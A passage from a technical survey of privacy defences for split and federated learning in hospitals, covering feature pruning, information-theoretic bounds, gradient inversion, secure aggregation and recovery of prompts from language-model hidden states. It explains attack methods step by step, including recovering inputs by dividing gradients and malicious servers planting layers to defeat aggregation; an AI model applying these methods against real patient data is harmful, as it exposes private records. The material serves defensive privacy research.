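*DISCO* (Singh, Chopra and colleagues, 2020) removes different parts of the features for different images. It adds a filter network that scores the encoder's channels for each image, and the device sets the rejected channels to zero before sending the features. A pruning ratio fixes the share of channels to remove.

Training resembles the game against a simulated attacker, except that the encoder stays out of it. The encoder and the server's layers minimise the task loss, the attacker minimises its own loss, and the filter, with parameters φ, follows

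min over φ of [ρ · L_task − L_attack]

where ρ weights accuracy against privacy. Because the encoder never adapts to the attacker, a provider could keep one encoder and swap in separate filters for race, gender or glasses. It could also change the pruning ratio after training, if it had trained the server's layers with several ratios.

Deleting a channel hides nothing if another channel contains much the same information, and Singh and colleagues found a lot of such repetition in ordinary encoders. DISCO therefore cuts the image into 64 patches, enlarges each to full size and processes it separately, so that each channel entering the main encoder holds a different patch. The device has to run its first layer 64 times per image, plus the filter network, which is a lot of computation for a cheap camera.

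In a reconstruction test, a white-box search reached an SSIM of 0.88 on unprotected features, 0.68 after adversarial training and 0.38 with DISCO. Task accuracy was 97.4%, 97.2% and 95.7%, respectively. The comparison overstates DISCO's advantage, because Singh and colleagues found that a trained decoder recovers more from DISCO's features than the search does, while the search was the stronger attack on the other methods.

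The server can also see which channels are zero. Hoefler and colleagues showed that the positions of the largest features can reveal most of a picture, but DISCO's pattern of zero channels is much coarser. With 64 channels, the pattern holds at most 64 bits, compared with about 2,300 bits for the 409 positions out of 8,192 in Hoefler and colleagues' work.

### Upper and lower bounds

Mireshghallah and colleagues used the size of the noise during training because estimating mutual information at every step would have taken too long. Deng and colleagues describe an exact formula for the mutual information of high-dimensional variables with arbitrary distributions as an open problem. The calculation needs the probability of every possible feature vector, and 10,000 X-rays cover very little of a 768-dimensional space. Researchers therefore work with bounds, and it matters a great deal whether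 a bound is upper or lower.

As with the attack loss in adversarial training, a trained classifier gives only a lower limit on what the features contain. The general form is the Barber–Agakov lower bound,

I(Y; Z) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(y|z)

which holds for any classifier q. A high value proves that there is a leak, but a low one proves nothing.

An upper bound would be far more reassuring. If half the patients are women and the features carry at most 0.1 bits about sex, at least 0.9 bits of uncertainty remain. By Fano's inequality, which relates remaining uncertainty to error, no classifier could then predict sex correctly more than about 68% of the time. So the bottleneck needs a lower bound on the information about the diagnosis, which any pneumonia classifier provides, and an upper bound on the information about the X-ray, which is harder to get.

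One candidate is CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound:

(1/N) Σ [log q(zᵢ|xᵢ) − log q(zⱼ|xᵢ)]

Here q is a model of which features an image is likely to produce, and j is another image picked at random. If the features fit their own image much better than a random one, they reveal a lot about it. The formula gives an upper bound when q is correct, but the result can be too low when q is learned. InfoScissors, a 2024 defence, trains encoders to minimise the formula's value.

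Deng and colleagues use CLUB as a guide but avoid training q. They pull the features of random pairs together by minimising the average of ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖². Dividing every feature by ten would cut this loss a hundredfold without removing any information, so the step protects privacy only because they add Gaussian noise afterwards. The same amount of noise hides more when the features are closer together.

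Inf2Guard, also from 2024, applies one template to several attacks. In outline, it minimises

I(U; Z) − β · I(Y; Z)

where U is whatever must stay private and β is a weight. *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory* (2024) lists membership inference, property inference and reconstruction among its targets, and credits it with privacy guarantees. For reconstruction, U is the image itself.

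According to Deng and colleagues, Inf2Guard approximates mutual information with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. As in TIPRDC, a network estimates the divergence by learning to tell whether features came from a given image or a different one. The estimate is zero if the network can only guess, and the divergence reaches its maximum of one bit if the network is always right, whether the features hold 20 bits about the X-ray or 20,000. The network is also a kind of attacker, so its failure gives only a lower bound on the leak. A guarantee in terms of the true mutual information helps a hospital only if the estimate is accurate.

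### Making the entropy computable

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization for Collaborative Inference Systems*, come closest to a usable upper bound. They work with the conditional entropy H(X|Z), the uncertainty about the image that remains once the attacker has the features. They prove that

ξ ≥ (1/2πe) · exp(2 · H(X|Z)/d)

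where d is the number of pixel values, ξ is the lowest average MSE that any attacker can achieve, and the entropy uses natural logarithms. The attacker's best guess is the average of all the images that could have produced the features, and its expected error is their variance. Among distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so high entropy implies a large variance. Each additional half bit of uncertainty per pixel value doubles the guaranteed error.

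Since H(X|Z) = H(X) − I(X; Z), and the encoder cannot change H(X), training has to reduce the mutual information. Xia and colleagues add Gaussian noise with covariance Σₚ to the features. They then assume that the noise-free features form a Gaussian mixture, meaning k bell-shaped clusters, where cluster i holds a share πᵢ of the records and has covariance Σᵢ. The entropy of a single Gaussian has an exact formula. A mixture's entropy has none, but it cannot exceed the average entropy of the clusters plus the uncertainty about which cluster a record belongs to. This gives

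I(X; Z) ≤ Σ πᵢ [−log πᵢ + ½ log(|Σᵢ + Σₚ| / |Σₚ|)]

Suppose there are ten equal clusters and 1,000 independent coordinates, and the variance within each cluster is three times the noise variance. Knowing the cluster gives log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and each coordinate adds ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit, for a total of about 1,003 bits. If training shrinks the clusters until their variance equals the noise variance, each coordinate adds only half a bit and the total falls to about 503 bits. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values, this reduction raises the guaranteed error by 25%.

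During training, the defender fits a new mixture at the start of each pass through the data and updates it with every batch. The defender also adds the bound on mutual information, multiplied by a weight, to the loss of an existing defence. After training, the client only has to add the noise.

The bound holds only if the features form such a mixture. It also depends on H(X), the entropy of natural images, which nobody knows, so Xia and colleagues replace it with a constant. A hospital can therefore use their measure to rank encoders but not to calculate the error the bound guarantees. Realistic images make up a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrangements, so the guaranteed error could be close to zero.

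The method was tested on a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs, split after its second convolutional layer. The attacker had the encoder's weights and all the training data, and trained a new decoder for each defence. All the defended versions also passed the features through an eight-channel bottleneck.

| Defence | Accuracy | Attacker's MSE | Accuracy with entropy term | MSE with entropy term |
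|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 0.0014 | – | – |
| Bottleneck only | 90.9% | 0.0041 | 90.7% | 0.0058 |
| NoPeek's penalty | 89.5% | 0.0082 | 89.8% | 0.0093 |
| PATROL (adversarial training) | 89.6% | 0.0293 | 89.7% | 0.0335 |
| Noise and adversarial training | 87.8% | 0.0336 | 87.6% | 0.0355 |

The entropy term improved every defence slightly, with almost no loss of accuracy. Across all seven defences tested, the average MSE rose by 12.9%, which lowers the PSNR by only about 0.5 dB. On faces, the MSE rose by 40%, which lowers the PSNR by about 1.5 dB. Adversarial training helped much more, perhaps partly because the test used the kind of attacker it trains against. With NoPeek's penalty, the attacker's reconstructions had a PSNR of about 21 dB, which is probably enough to recognise many of the pictures.

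### Projecting and averaging features

Two designs from 2026 remove information during split learning. Both use the U-shaped arrangement, in which the hospital keeps its labels, and assume an honest-but-curious server.

*LightSplit* reduces the number of features with a fixed random projection. Before training, the server draws a matrix R whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and sends it to every client. The client sends

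z̃ = Rᵀz

instead of z. On CIFAR-10 this can turn 4,096 numbers into 512, which cuts the traffic for five clients over 100 passes through the data from 153 to 19 gigabytes. In two dimensions, projecting onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) turns both (3, 4) and (5, 2.5) into the single number 5. The server knows R but cannot tell which vector the client had. Each number it receives also mixes all the original features, so there is no list of positions to leak. Random projections roughly preserve the distances between vectors, which is why the server can still separate the classes.

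However, the encoder trains through R, so it can learn to place information where the projection will preserve it, and this may preserve details of the image too. LightSplit therefore adds a compaction loss, the average squared distance between each record's projected features and the mean for its class. This is meant to make patients with the same diagnosis hard for the server to tell apart. As with the loss of Deng and colleagues, the encoder can lower it by shrinking all the features, and because LightSplit adds no noise, an attacker could scale them back up.

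On CIFAR-10, an eightfold projection cut the SSIM of the SDAR attack from 0.83 to 0.52. Adding a compaction weight of 0.01 lowered it to 0.37, but a weight of 0.1 raised it to 0.53. The UnSplit attack on handwritten digits returned black images with identical error at every setting. This suggests that the attack failed entirely, so its error is a poor measure of how much information the features still held.

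The accuracy loss depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, a 32-fold projection lowered accuracy from 59.5% to about 51% when the server used R to expand the vectors again. Compaction also worked badly when clients kept separate encoders, where a weight of 0.01 increased the relative accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 from 9% to 33%. *LightSplit* offers no formal guarantee and does not address label leakage or malicious servers. The server can still learn what a typical member of each class looks like.

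In *Guarding the Middle*, Zaland and colleagues hide each client in a group. Every client adds Gaussian noise to its images and encodes them. A parameter server then averages the features of at least k clients and passes on

z_group = (1/|G|) Σ z_c

where G is the group and z_c the features of client c. The threat model covers only the training server, which runs the middle layers. The parameter server receives each client's own features, so the hospitals have to trust it. If k is 3 and two hospitals collude with the training server, they can subtract their own features and recover the third hospital's exactly.

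With ResNet-18 and groups of three, combining averaging and noise lowered the SSIM of reconstructed CIFAR-10 images from 0.95 to 0.55. Averaging alone gave 0.75, and noise alone, at twice the strength, gave 0.92. But on pictures of clothing, the attacker's MSE fell from 0.66 to 0.43, so by that measure the defence made the reconstructions more accurate. Final accuracy dropped by about 2 to 2.5%. The paper gives no privacy parameter for its noise, so it offers no usable differential-privacy guarantee.

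It is also unclear how the averaging works in practice. The three hospitals would get the same output back even if their patients had different diagnoses, which should make training difficult. The published pseudocode has no step that averages features, so the experiments may have used a different version.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What the defender trains | Extra work on the device for each input | What it establishes about leakage |
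|---|---|---|---|
| Shredder | Noise only | Draw, sort and add noise | An estimate that could be too high or too low |
| NoPeek | Encoder and server's layers | None | A dependence score, but no bound |
| DISCO | Encoder, filter and server's layers | Process 64 patches and run the filter | What one attacker recovers, a lower bound |
| Inf2Guard | Encoder | Little | In practice, a lower bound from a trained network |
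| Conditional entropy maximisation | Encoder and server's layers | Add noise | An upper bound, if the mixture fits |
| LightSplit | Encoder and server's layers | One matrix multiplication | Results of particular attacks |
| Guarding the Middle | Encoder and server's layers | Add noise to the image | Results of particular attacks |

Shredder is the only method in this section that a hospital can use if it buys a finished diagnostic model and cannot retrain it. The hospital would do better to draw the noise without the saved order, though this would probably reduce accuracy more.

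If the hospitals train their own encoder, conditional entropy maximisation is the most attractive addition. It barely reduces accuracy, and they can combine it with adversarial training, which gave the lowest reconstruction quality in the tests of Xia and colleagues. NoPeek is simpler to implement but gave much less protection. LightSplit makes most sense when bandwidth is the main constraint, though its projection matrix R takes some memory. For an eightfold projection of 4,096 features, R has 2.1 million entries, about 25 times the number of weights in the client's own layers. A device could regenerate R from a short random seed instead of storing it.

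All seven methods need a known task, because the task determines which information is unnecessary. Hospitals that publish features for future research on other diseases cannot write down I(Y; Z), because they do not yet know the labels Y. They could still train an autoencoder and apply NoPeek's penalty to race, but, as with TIPRDC, this would not hide the image.

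## Protecting the updates shared in federated learning

In federated learning, the hospitals share changes to the model's weights instead of features. Because these changes depend on the patients' images, the server can sometimes reconstruct the images from them.

### How a gradient gives away an input

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights A and adds a list of constants b, called biases. Output i is yᵢ = Aᵢ · x + bᵢ, where Aᵢ is row i of the table. Raising the bias slightly raises the output by the same amount. Raising a weight raises the output by that amount times the input value it multiplies. The gradients are therefore

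∂L/∂bᵢ = ∂L/∂yᵢ and ∂L/∂Aᵢ = (∂L/∂yᵢ) · x

If the bias gradient is not zero, dividing the weight gradient by it returns the input x, as Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) explain in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*.

Suppose the input is three pixels with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and the slope of the loss with respect to one output is −0.4. The hospital sends gradients of −0.08, −0.36 and −0.20 for that output's weights and −0.4 for its bias. The server divides each weight gradient by the bias gradient and recovers the three pixel values exactly, without training data or a search.

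When a batch contains two patients, their gradients are added together. If the second patient's pixels are 0.7, 0.4 and 0, with a slope of −0.1, the sums are −0.15, −0.40 and −0.20 for the weights and −0.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight sums by the bias sum gives 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, a blend that is 80% the first patient. But many networks replace negative outputs with zero, so a patient whose output is negative contributes nothing to that output's gradients. If only one patient in the batch makes an output positive, the division returns that patient's input exactly.

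In most image classifiers the linear layers come last, so the division returns features instead of pixels. The server has the whole model, so it can then try to reconstruct the images from the features. *Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) argues that this is the main cause of leakage. In its experiments, 100 simulated devices each held 40 photographs from two classes, and the average features of each class were recovered from the updates. After each device had trained for one pass over its data in batches of 32, the recovered averages had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the real ones. After ten passes, the correlation was 0.70 to 0.82. When the devices held photographs from many classes, it was below 0.5 even after one pass.

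A pneumonia model has only two classes, so it resembles the case in which shared updates leak information. However, features averaged over thousands of patients don't describe any individual patient. The risk is greater for a hospital that trains on only a few patients.

### Matching gradients

Gradient inversion works on more kinds of layer. The server knows the weights it sent out, so it can compute the gradient that any image would produce. It starts from a random image and adjusts the pixels until this gradient matches the hospital's. A common version is

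x* = argmin over x of [1 − cos(g(x), g*)] + λ · TV(x)

where g* is the hospital's gradient, g(x) is the gradient for the current guess, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction. TV is the same smoothness penalty that He and colleagues used to invert features. The server usually works out the label first, from the gradients of the last layer. Jiang and colleagues note that this is harder when several patients in a batch share a label, as they must in a two-way diagnosis.

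Large batches make the attack harder because the server sees only the average gradient, which is nearly the same for many different sets of images. A batch of 32 X-rays has 1.6 million unknown pixel values for the server to recover. In experiments, Guo and colleagues found worse reconstructions with larger batches and images. They also prove an upper bound on the total reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the resolution. The proof is weaker evidence than the experiments because the total would grow at this rate even if the error per pixel stayed the same, and because it assumes a bowl-shaped objective that neural networks don't have.

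It also helps if the hospital takes several local steps, changing its weights after every batch but sending only the total change, because the server then has to guess the weights in between. Guo and colleagues found that this ordinary way of running federated learning already resists gradient matching. Leakage can still build up over many rounds, so Tan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, limit it. If each round reveals at most κ bits about a hospital's data, n rounds reveal at most n · κ. They enforce the limit by adding noise to the data, which has far fewer dimensions than the model.

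More local training may increase the risk of attribute inference. *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers* (2021) describes an attack that used users' updates to infer their gender and whether they were overweight. The attack's accuracy tended to rise with the number of local passes, as each model adapted to its user's data. Keeping some layers on the device cut that accuracy by 10% to 20%.

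TAPPFL (task-agnostic privacy-preserving federated learning, 2024) defends against this kind of attribute inference. Like TIPRDC, it trains encoders to remove a specified attribute while keeping as much other information about the data as possible, so it would also do little to hide the image.

### Defences that change the features or the images

Sun and colleagues' defence, usually called Soteria, alters the gradient of one linear layer. For each training image, the client does the following:

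1. It computes all the gradients as usual.
2. It estimates, for each feature entering the chosen layer, how much the rebuilt image would change if that feature were zero.
3. It sets the highest-scoring features to zero and recomputes the weight gradient of that layer alone.
4. It uses this altered gradient, with the original gradients of the other layers, to update its model.

In the three-pixel example, zeroing the second value would change the weight gradient to −0.08, 0 and −0.20, and division would return 0.2, 0 and 0.5. Accuracy holds up because the rest of the network still learns from the real features. Sun and colleagues tested Soteria against gradient matching on single images. Removing 50% to 60% of the layer's gradient made photographs unrecognisable, whereas pruning 80% of the whole model's gradient did not. The team also proved a minimum distance between the real and the rebuilt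 image, but only for an attacker who inverts the altered features.

Gao, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-preserving Collaborative Learning with Automatic Transformation Search*, transform the images before training. They build each transformation from up to three of 50 standard operations, such as shifting an image or changing its contrast, and try 1,500 of the 127,550 possibilities. To score a transformation's privacy, they move in small steps from a random image to the transformed one and measure how closely the gradients of the two images match at each step. An attacker can follow a steadily improving match to the image, but gets little guidance if the match stays flat until the last moment. They use a second score, computed on an untrained network, to remove transformations likely to hurt accuracy. The search takes about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. They then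 apply to each training image a transformation picked at random from the best few.

Gao and colleagues measured PSNR against the transformed image, because the hospital trains on that image. This is a reasonable test of the attack but a poor test of privacy, because a shifted X-ray with odd contrast still shows the patient's anatomy. If the attacker recovers it, the transformation has protected very little.

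Anti-GAN defends against a malicious participant who uses the shared model to train an image generator, the attack that Pasquini and colleagues simulated. Zhang and Luo (2020), in *Exploiting Defenses against GAN-Based Feature Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, have the victim train a generator of its own. Its images must resemble the real ones in the simple patterns that a network's first layer detects, but a penalty on the pixel variance in each small window scrambles their appearance. The victim then blends each real image x once with a generated image x′ of the same class,

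x̂ = μx + (1 − μ)x′

and trains only on the blends. On handwritten digits with μ = 0.5, this lowered accuracy by 5%. Training on the generated images alone lowered it by 22%.

Zhang and Luo judged the attacker's reconstructions by eye and found almost nothing recognisable from CIFAR-10, but some readable digits. They argue that even an attacker who recovers x̂ cannot recover x, because x′ acts as a mask used only once. That would be true if x′ were completely random, but it is a picture of the same kind of object, and at μ = 0.5 x̂ still contains the real image at half strength.

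Two defences from 2025 are aimed at medical images. Jiang, Firouzi and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks for Biomedical Images via Learnable Data Perturbation*, apply the minimax idea inside each client. The client adds Gaussian noise to its features, then passes them to both a classifier and a decoder. The decoder tries to maximise the correlation r between the rebuilt and the real image, while the rest of the network minimises

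L_task + α · |r|

The server tried to reconstruct images from the weight changes produced by five local passes on batches of eight images. The defence prevented it from recovering anything recognisable. Without the defence, the server recovered clear pictures, so taking several local steps is not always enough to protect the images.

The source of the protection is unclear. Raising the average noise from 0.0001 to 1 hardly affected the attacker's PSNR, which suggests that the extra loss term matters more. An attacker who added this term to the gradient-matching formula might do much better, but the paper leaves attackers who learn the defence to future work. The published pseudocode also updates the whole network in both steps, so the second step trains the decoder to fail. The paper reports that the defence lowered the attacker's accuracy at classifying rebuilt images by 12.5%, which is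 one image in a batch of eight.

In the shadow defence of Jiang and colleagues, each client uses an image generator, the shadow model, to imitate the attacker. The client fine-tunes the shadow model on each training image and compares the result with the original. It then adds more noise to the areas that the shadow model rebuilds well and less to the areas that the classifier uses to detect disease. The client trains on these noisy images and increases the noise as training proceeds.

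The shadow defence was tested with nine clients on chest X-rays and retinal photographs. One client had a single image, as a worst case. With Soteria, the PSNR of rebuilt X-rays was 15.1 dB, the same as with no defence, while the shadow defence lowered it to 11.4 dB. However, in the regions that mattered most to the classifier, the SSIM fell only from 0.79 to 0.51, so a good deal of the structure there survived. The next table gives each defence's main result.

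| Defence | Data | Attack | Reconstruction without and with the defence | Task performance without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria | CIFAR-10 and digits | Gradient matching, one image | MSE up to 160 times that of rival defences | No loss up to an MSE of 0.8 |
| Searched transformations | CIFAR-100 | Gradient matching, one image | 13.9 dB, 7.6 dB | 76.9%, 77.9% accuracy |
| Anti-GAN | Digits | Image generator | Some digits still readable | 5% lower accuracy |
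| Noise and minimax training | Blood cells | Gradient matching, eight images | 14.1 dB, 6.0 to 6.6 dB | About 90% accuracy with the defence |
| Shadow defence | Chest X-rays | Gradient matching with an image generator | 15.1 dB, 11.4 dB | F1 score 0.978, 0.967 |

The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms in a single number, with 1 being perfect.

### Early training is the weak point

Most of these tests used attacks that took no account of the defence. Balunović and colleagues instead asked what the best possible attacker would do. If g is the gradient that the server receives, this attacker looks for the image that makes

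log p(g|x) + log p(x)

as large as possible, averaged over a small neighbourhood of x. The first term measures how likely the defence is to turn image x into gradient g. The second measures how plausible x is as an image, for which they use smoothness. If the defence adds Gaussian noise, the first term amounts to the squared distance between gradients, so earlier attacks are special cases that assume a particular defence.

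An attacker who assumes the wrong defence reconstructs images less accurately. When the defence deleted a random half of the gradient and added Gaussian noise, the best of three standard attacks reached 18.7 dB on CIFAR-10 with an untrained network, while the attack built for this defence reached 20.7 dB. After 500 training steps, the scores were 16.7 and 18.7 dB, respectively.

Three published defences fared worse:

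- **Soteria** changes the gradient of only one layer, so the attacker discards that layer and matches the others. An attacker who doesn't know which layer to discard can try each in turn.
- **Searched transformations** failed against an existing gradient-matching attack when the network was new. Gradients from an untrained network are easy to invert whatever the image looks like. Gao and colleagues scored the recipes' privacy on a partly trained network, which may be why they missed this.
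- **PRECODE**, a 2021 defence, adds a random bottleneck near the end of the network. In a network made only of linear layers, the first layer's gradients still contain the image, and dividing them recovered it perfectly.

After the tenth training step, the pictures recovered from all three were very close to the originals. Soteria and the transformations leaked less as training went on, so a defence that looks safe on a finished model may have exposed patients in the first few rounds. These attacks all used a batch of one image and fairly small networks. They show that the defences are unreliable, but not that every hospital using one is exposed.

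Starting from a pretrained model may not solve the problem, because pretrained weights make early gradients more revealing, as Jiang and colleagues note. They also expect leakage to grow during training if clients share their batch-normalisation statistics (running averages of the features' means and variances). These averages become more accurate over time and help the attacker choose between candidate images. Hospitals should therefore test a defence in the first rounds and again near the end.

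### Does gradient inversion work in practice?

Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the shared weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the project was not extended. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) describe the case in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* and think such fears are often exaggerated.

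The attacker had nearly every advantage: one image per batch, a known label and a strengthened attack. Part of the attack's improvement comes from batch normalisation. Clients usually report a running mean made up of 90% of the old mean and 10% of the new batch's mean. If the server sent out a mean of 0.50 and gets back 0.53, the batch's own mean was 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.80. The attacker can then look for an image with exactly this mean.

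Even so, the attack mostly failed on modern networks. Of five image classifiers working on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure. Three object detectors leaked nothing when trained normally, but one leaked faint outlines when it used stored averages for normalisation instead of the current batch's statistics. Small design choices mattered a lot. The attack worked on one version of ResNet-18 but not on another that differed only in the order of operations inside each block, so a hospital can't assume that its network is safe because a similar one was.

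Valadi and colleagues also propose a test that needs less computation than a full attack. Like Gao and colleagues' privacy score, it moves in steps from noise to the real image. At each point it checks whether a step towards the image improves the gradient match more than ten random steps of the same length. For the detectors in normal training, a random step improved the match more 88% to 97% of the time, so the gradient match would have given an attacker almost no guidance towards the image. The test is more convincing when it rules out an attack than when it suggests one would work, because two classifiers resisted the attack even though the step towards the image almost always improved the match more than the random ones.

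Guo and colleagues similarly found that gradient matching needs few assumptions but performs poorly, while attacks with image generators depend on a suitable generator or other special conditions. Malicious servers can do much better by changing the model, but clients can detect this. When clients fine-tuned only a small part of a large model, attackers recovered small images but failed on large ones.

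These results may not apply directly to the hospitals. Valadi and colleagues exclude attackers who have learned what the client's images look like, but a server could easily learn this by training a generator on public chest X-rays. They also studied only images, whereas the Swedish model used tables of patient data. Networks for such data often begin with a linear layer whose input is the record itself. Five of the seven researchers work at Scaleout Systems, which sells federated-learning software, though the team reports the cases where its attack succeeded.

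The attack on undefended chest X-rays in the shadow-defence study is the closest to the hospitals' situation. It used full-size images, a generator and shared normalisation statistics, and reached an average SSIM of 0.49. That score probably overstates the leak, because Jiang and colleagues compared each rebuilt image with the real image it most resembled, and any two chest X-rays look fairly alike. The score for an average chest X-ray would have been a useful baseline.

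Attacks are also still improving. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* lists attacks that handle large batches, combine several rounds or recover text. *No More Guessing* (2026) presents an attack with verifiable results, which matters because a generator can produce a convincing X-ray that doesn't belong to any real person.

A server that follows the protocol and has no X-rays of its own probably cannot rebuild full-size scans from a modern network trained in large batches. A server with a good generator and the normalisation statistics is a more serious threat. Withholding the statistics helps only partly, because the server can estimate them from similar images.

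### What secure aggregation adds

The server needs only the sum of the hospitals' updates, and secure aggregation hides everything else from it. In the usual design, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose three hospitals have updates of 2, 5 and 3 for some weight. The first and second share the secret 7, the first and third share −4, and the second and third share 10. The first sends 2 + 7 − 4 = 5, the second sends 5 − 7 + 10 = 8, and the third sends 3 + 4 − 10 = −3. The server adds these and gets 10, the correct total. Real systems draw the secrets from a very large range and let the sums wrap around, so that a single masked number reveals nothing about the hospital's update.

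This doesn't reduce accuracy, although Sun and colleagues consider the extra computation a real burden. It also makes gradient inversion harder. If five hospitals each train on a batch of 32, the server receives the combined effect of 160 patients, without information about which hospital any of them attended.

The sum itself remains exposed, and Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers inferred private information from aggregated updates alone. Five hospitals is also a small group. If four of them collude with the server, they can recover the fifth's update exactly, as with averaged features.

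A malicious server can also insert a wide linear layer into the model before sending it out, with each output set to respond to very few images. If only one patient among the 160 activates an output, the other patients add nothing to its gradients. Dividing the summed weight gradient by the summed bias gradient then recovers that patient's input despite the aggregation. Guo and colleagues advise clients to check the model for such changes before training it.

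Nor does secure aggregation prevent membership inference, which needs only the finished model.

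## Protecting text sent to a shared language model

The five hospitals might also want a large language model to summarise their doctors' notes. If the model is too big for their own machines, they can split it between those machines and a server, as they would for X-rays.

Text is easier to recover than an image. A language model reads a note as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed, public vocabulary. Meta's Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so an attacker only has to pick one of those candidates at each position, and can often check each guess. To recover an X-ray, the attacker has to estimate every pixel, with no way to confirm that an estimate is exactly right.

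Researchers also measure an attack's success differently for text. A token is either right or wrong, so they count the share of tokens recovered exactly or use ROUGE scores, which run from 0 to 1. ROUGE-1 measures how many words two texts share, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. These scores can understate a leak, because recovering "nice" instead of "good" counts as an error even though the attacker has learned much the same thing.

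### Splitting a language model

The model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. A stack of transformer layers then updates each vector using information from earlier tokens but not later ones. A layer's output vectors are called its hidden states. When a hospital runs a 100-token note through the first layers of Llama-2-7B, it sends the server 100 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. The server runs the remaining layers and predicts the next token.

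A hospital may also want to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the hospital's own notes. The label for each position is then the next token of the note. As Liu and colleagues point out, sharing the labels therefore reveals the text, so the hospital needs the U-shaped arrangement.

In the simplest attack on hidden states, the attacker trains a classifier, similar to the attribute classifier, on known text to predict the token at each position. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) ran this attack on Llama-2-7B, split after the fourth of its 32 layers. Without a defence, the attack recovered 88.4% of the tokens in airline reviews, 85.1% in medical text and 94.7% in legal cases.

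Running more layers on the client barely improves protection. On medical text, a similar test recovered 84.7% of tokens after layer 4, 80.7% after layer 8, 80.2% after layer 12 and 81.1% after layer 16. In the image classifiers that He and colleagues attacked, however, reconstructions got much worse with depth. A likely reason is that each transformer layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so some information about the original token remains even in the later layers.

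### Different prompts, different hidden states

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state at their last token. If r(s; θ) is that hidden state for prompt s in a model with weights θ, then with probability one

s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ).

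Mathematicians call such a function injective. The theorem assumes that the weights start at random values from a continuous distribution, that training takes a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, and that every component is a smooth function of a kind called analytic. The argument goes like this:

1. Take two prompts and consider the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the weights. This function is analytic too.
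2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a line drawn on a plane.
3. The researchers construct one setting of the weights for which the two prompts have different hidden states, which rules out zero everywhere.
4. Random starting weights land on a set with no volume with probability zero, and gradient descent cannot squeeze a region that has volume into one that has none.
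5. The number of prompts up to the model's maximum length is finite, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

Someone could still build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. Computers also round numbers, which the proof does not cover. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no matches.

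They also turned the theorem into an attack, SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so the attacker runs candidate tokens through the model until one produces exactly the hidden state the client sent. The attacker then keeps that token and repeats the process for each later position. With a vocabulary of 128,255 tokens, a ten-token prompt takes at most 1.3 million trials, whereas there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token prompts.

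Using gradients to choose which candidates to try first makes the attack much faster. On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts perfectly in 28 seconds on average, compared with over an hour when it tried candidates in random order. It also recovered prompts perfectly from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to four bits, where it had to try only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

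The theorem implies that the last hidden state alone determines the whole prompt, but it doesn't guarantee an efficient way to compute the prompt from that state. SIPIT uses the states at all positions, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovery from the last state alone to future work. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from hidden states to the model's output probabilities, and notes that trained networks can often recover a prompt from those probabilities in practice. A hospital should therefore treat stored hidden states like the notes themselves. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data-protection law should do the same.

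### What noise changes

Injectivity guarantees that different prompts produce different hidden states, but not how far apart those states are. If the client adds random noise, two prompts can produce the same noisy vector, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the vector identifies the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still recovers the prompt if the noise at each position is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidate hidden states.

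In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest sampled prompts were 0.129 apart. If the closest candidates for a token are also 0.129 apart, the guarantee holds for noise shorter than half that distance, 0.0645. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of 4,096 coordinates has a length of about 64σ, so the guarantee no longer holds once σ exceeds 0.001.

That does not mean the prompt is safe. The noise has to push the hidden state more than 0.0645 towards a wrong candidate to make it look closer than the right one, and noise typically moves the state by only σ in any single direction. An attacker who tries every candidate and picks the closest would still almost always be right at σ = 0.01, ten times the guaranteed limit. Noise protects the text only when it is comparable to the gaps between candidates, and noise that large may also disrupt the computation in the server's layers.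 Noorbakhsh and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.1 after every client layer of Llama-2-7B, and their classifier still recovered 69% to 89% of tokens.

### Privacy adapters

Noorbakhsh and colleagues instead train small modules, called privacy adapters, that rewrite the hidden states before they leave the client. They insert one after each of the client's four layers and leave all the original weights unchanged. Each adapter G turns a hidden state h into

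G(h) = LN(W_up · GELU(LN(W_down · h)))

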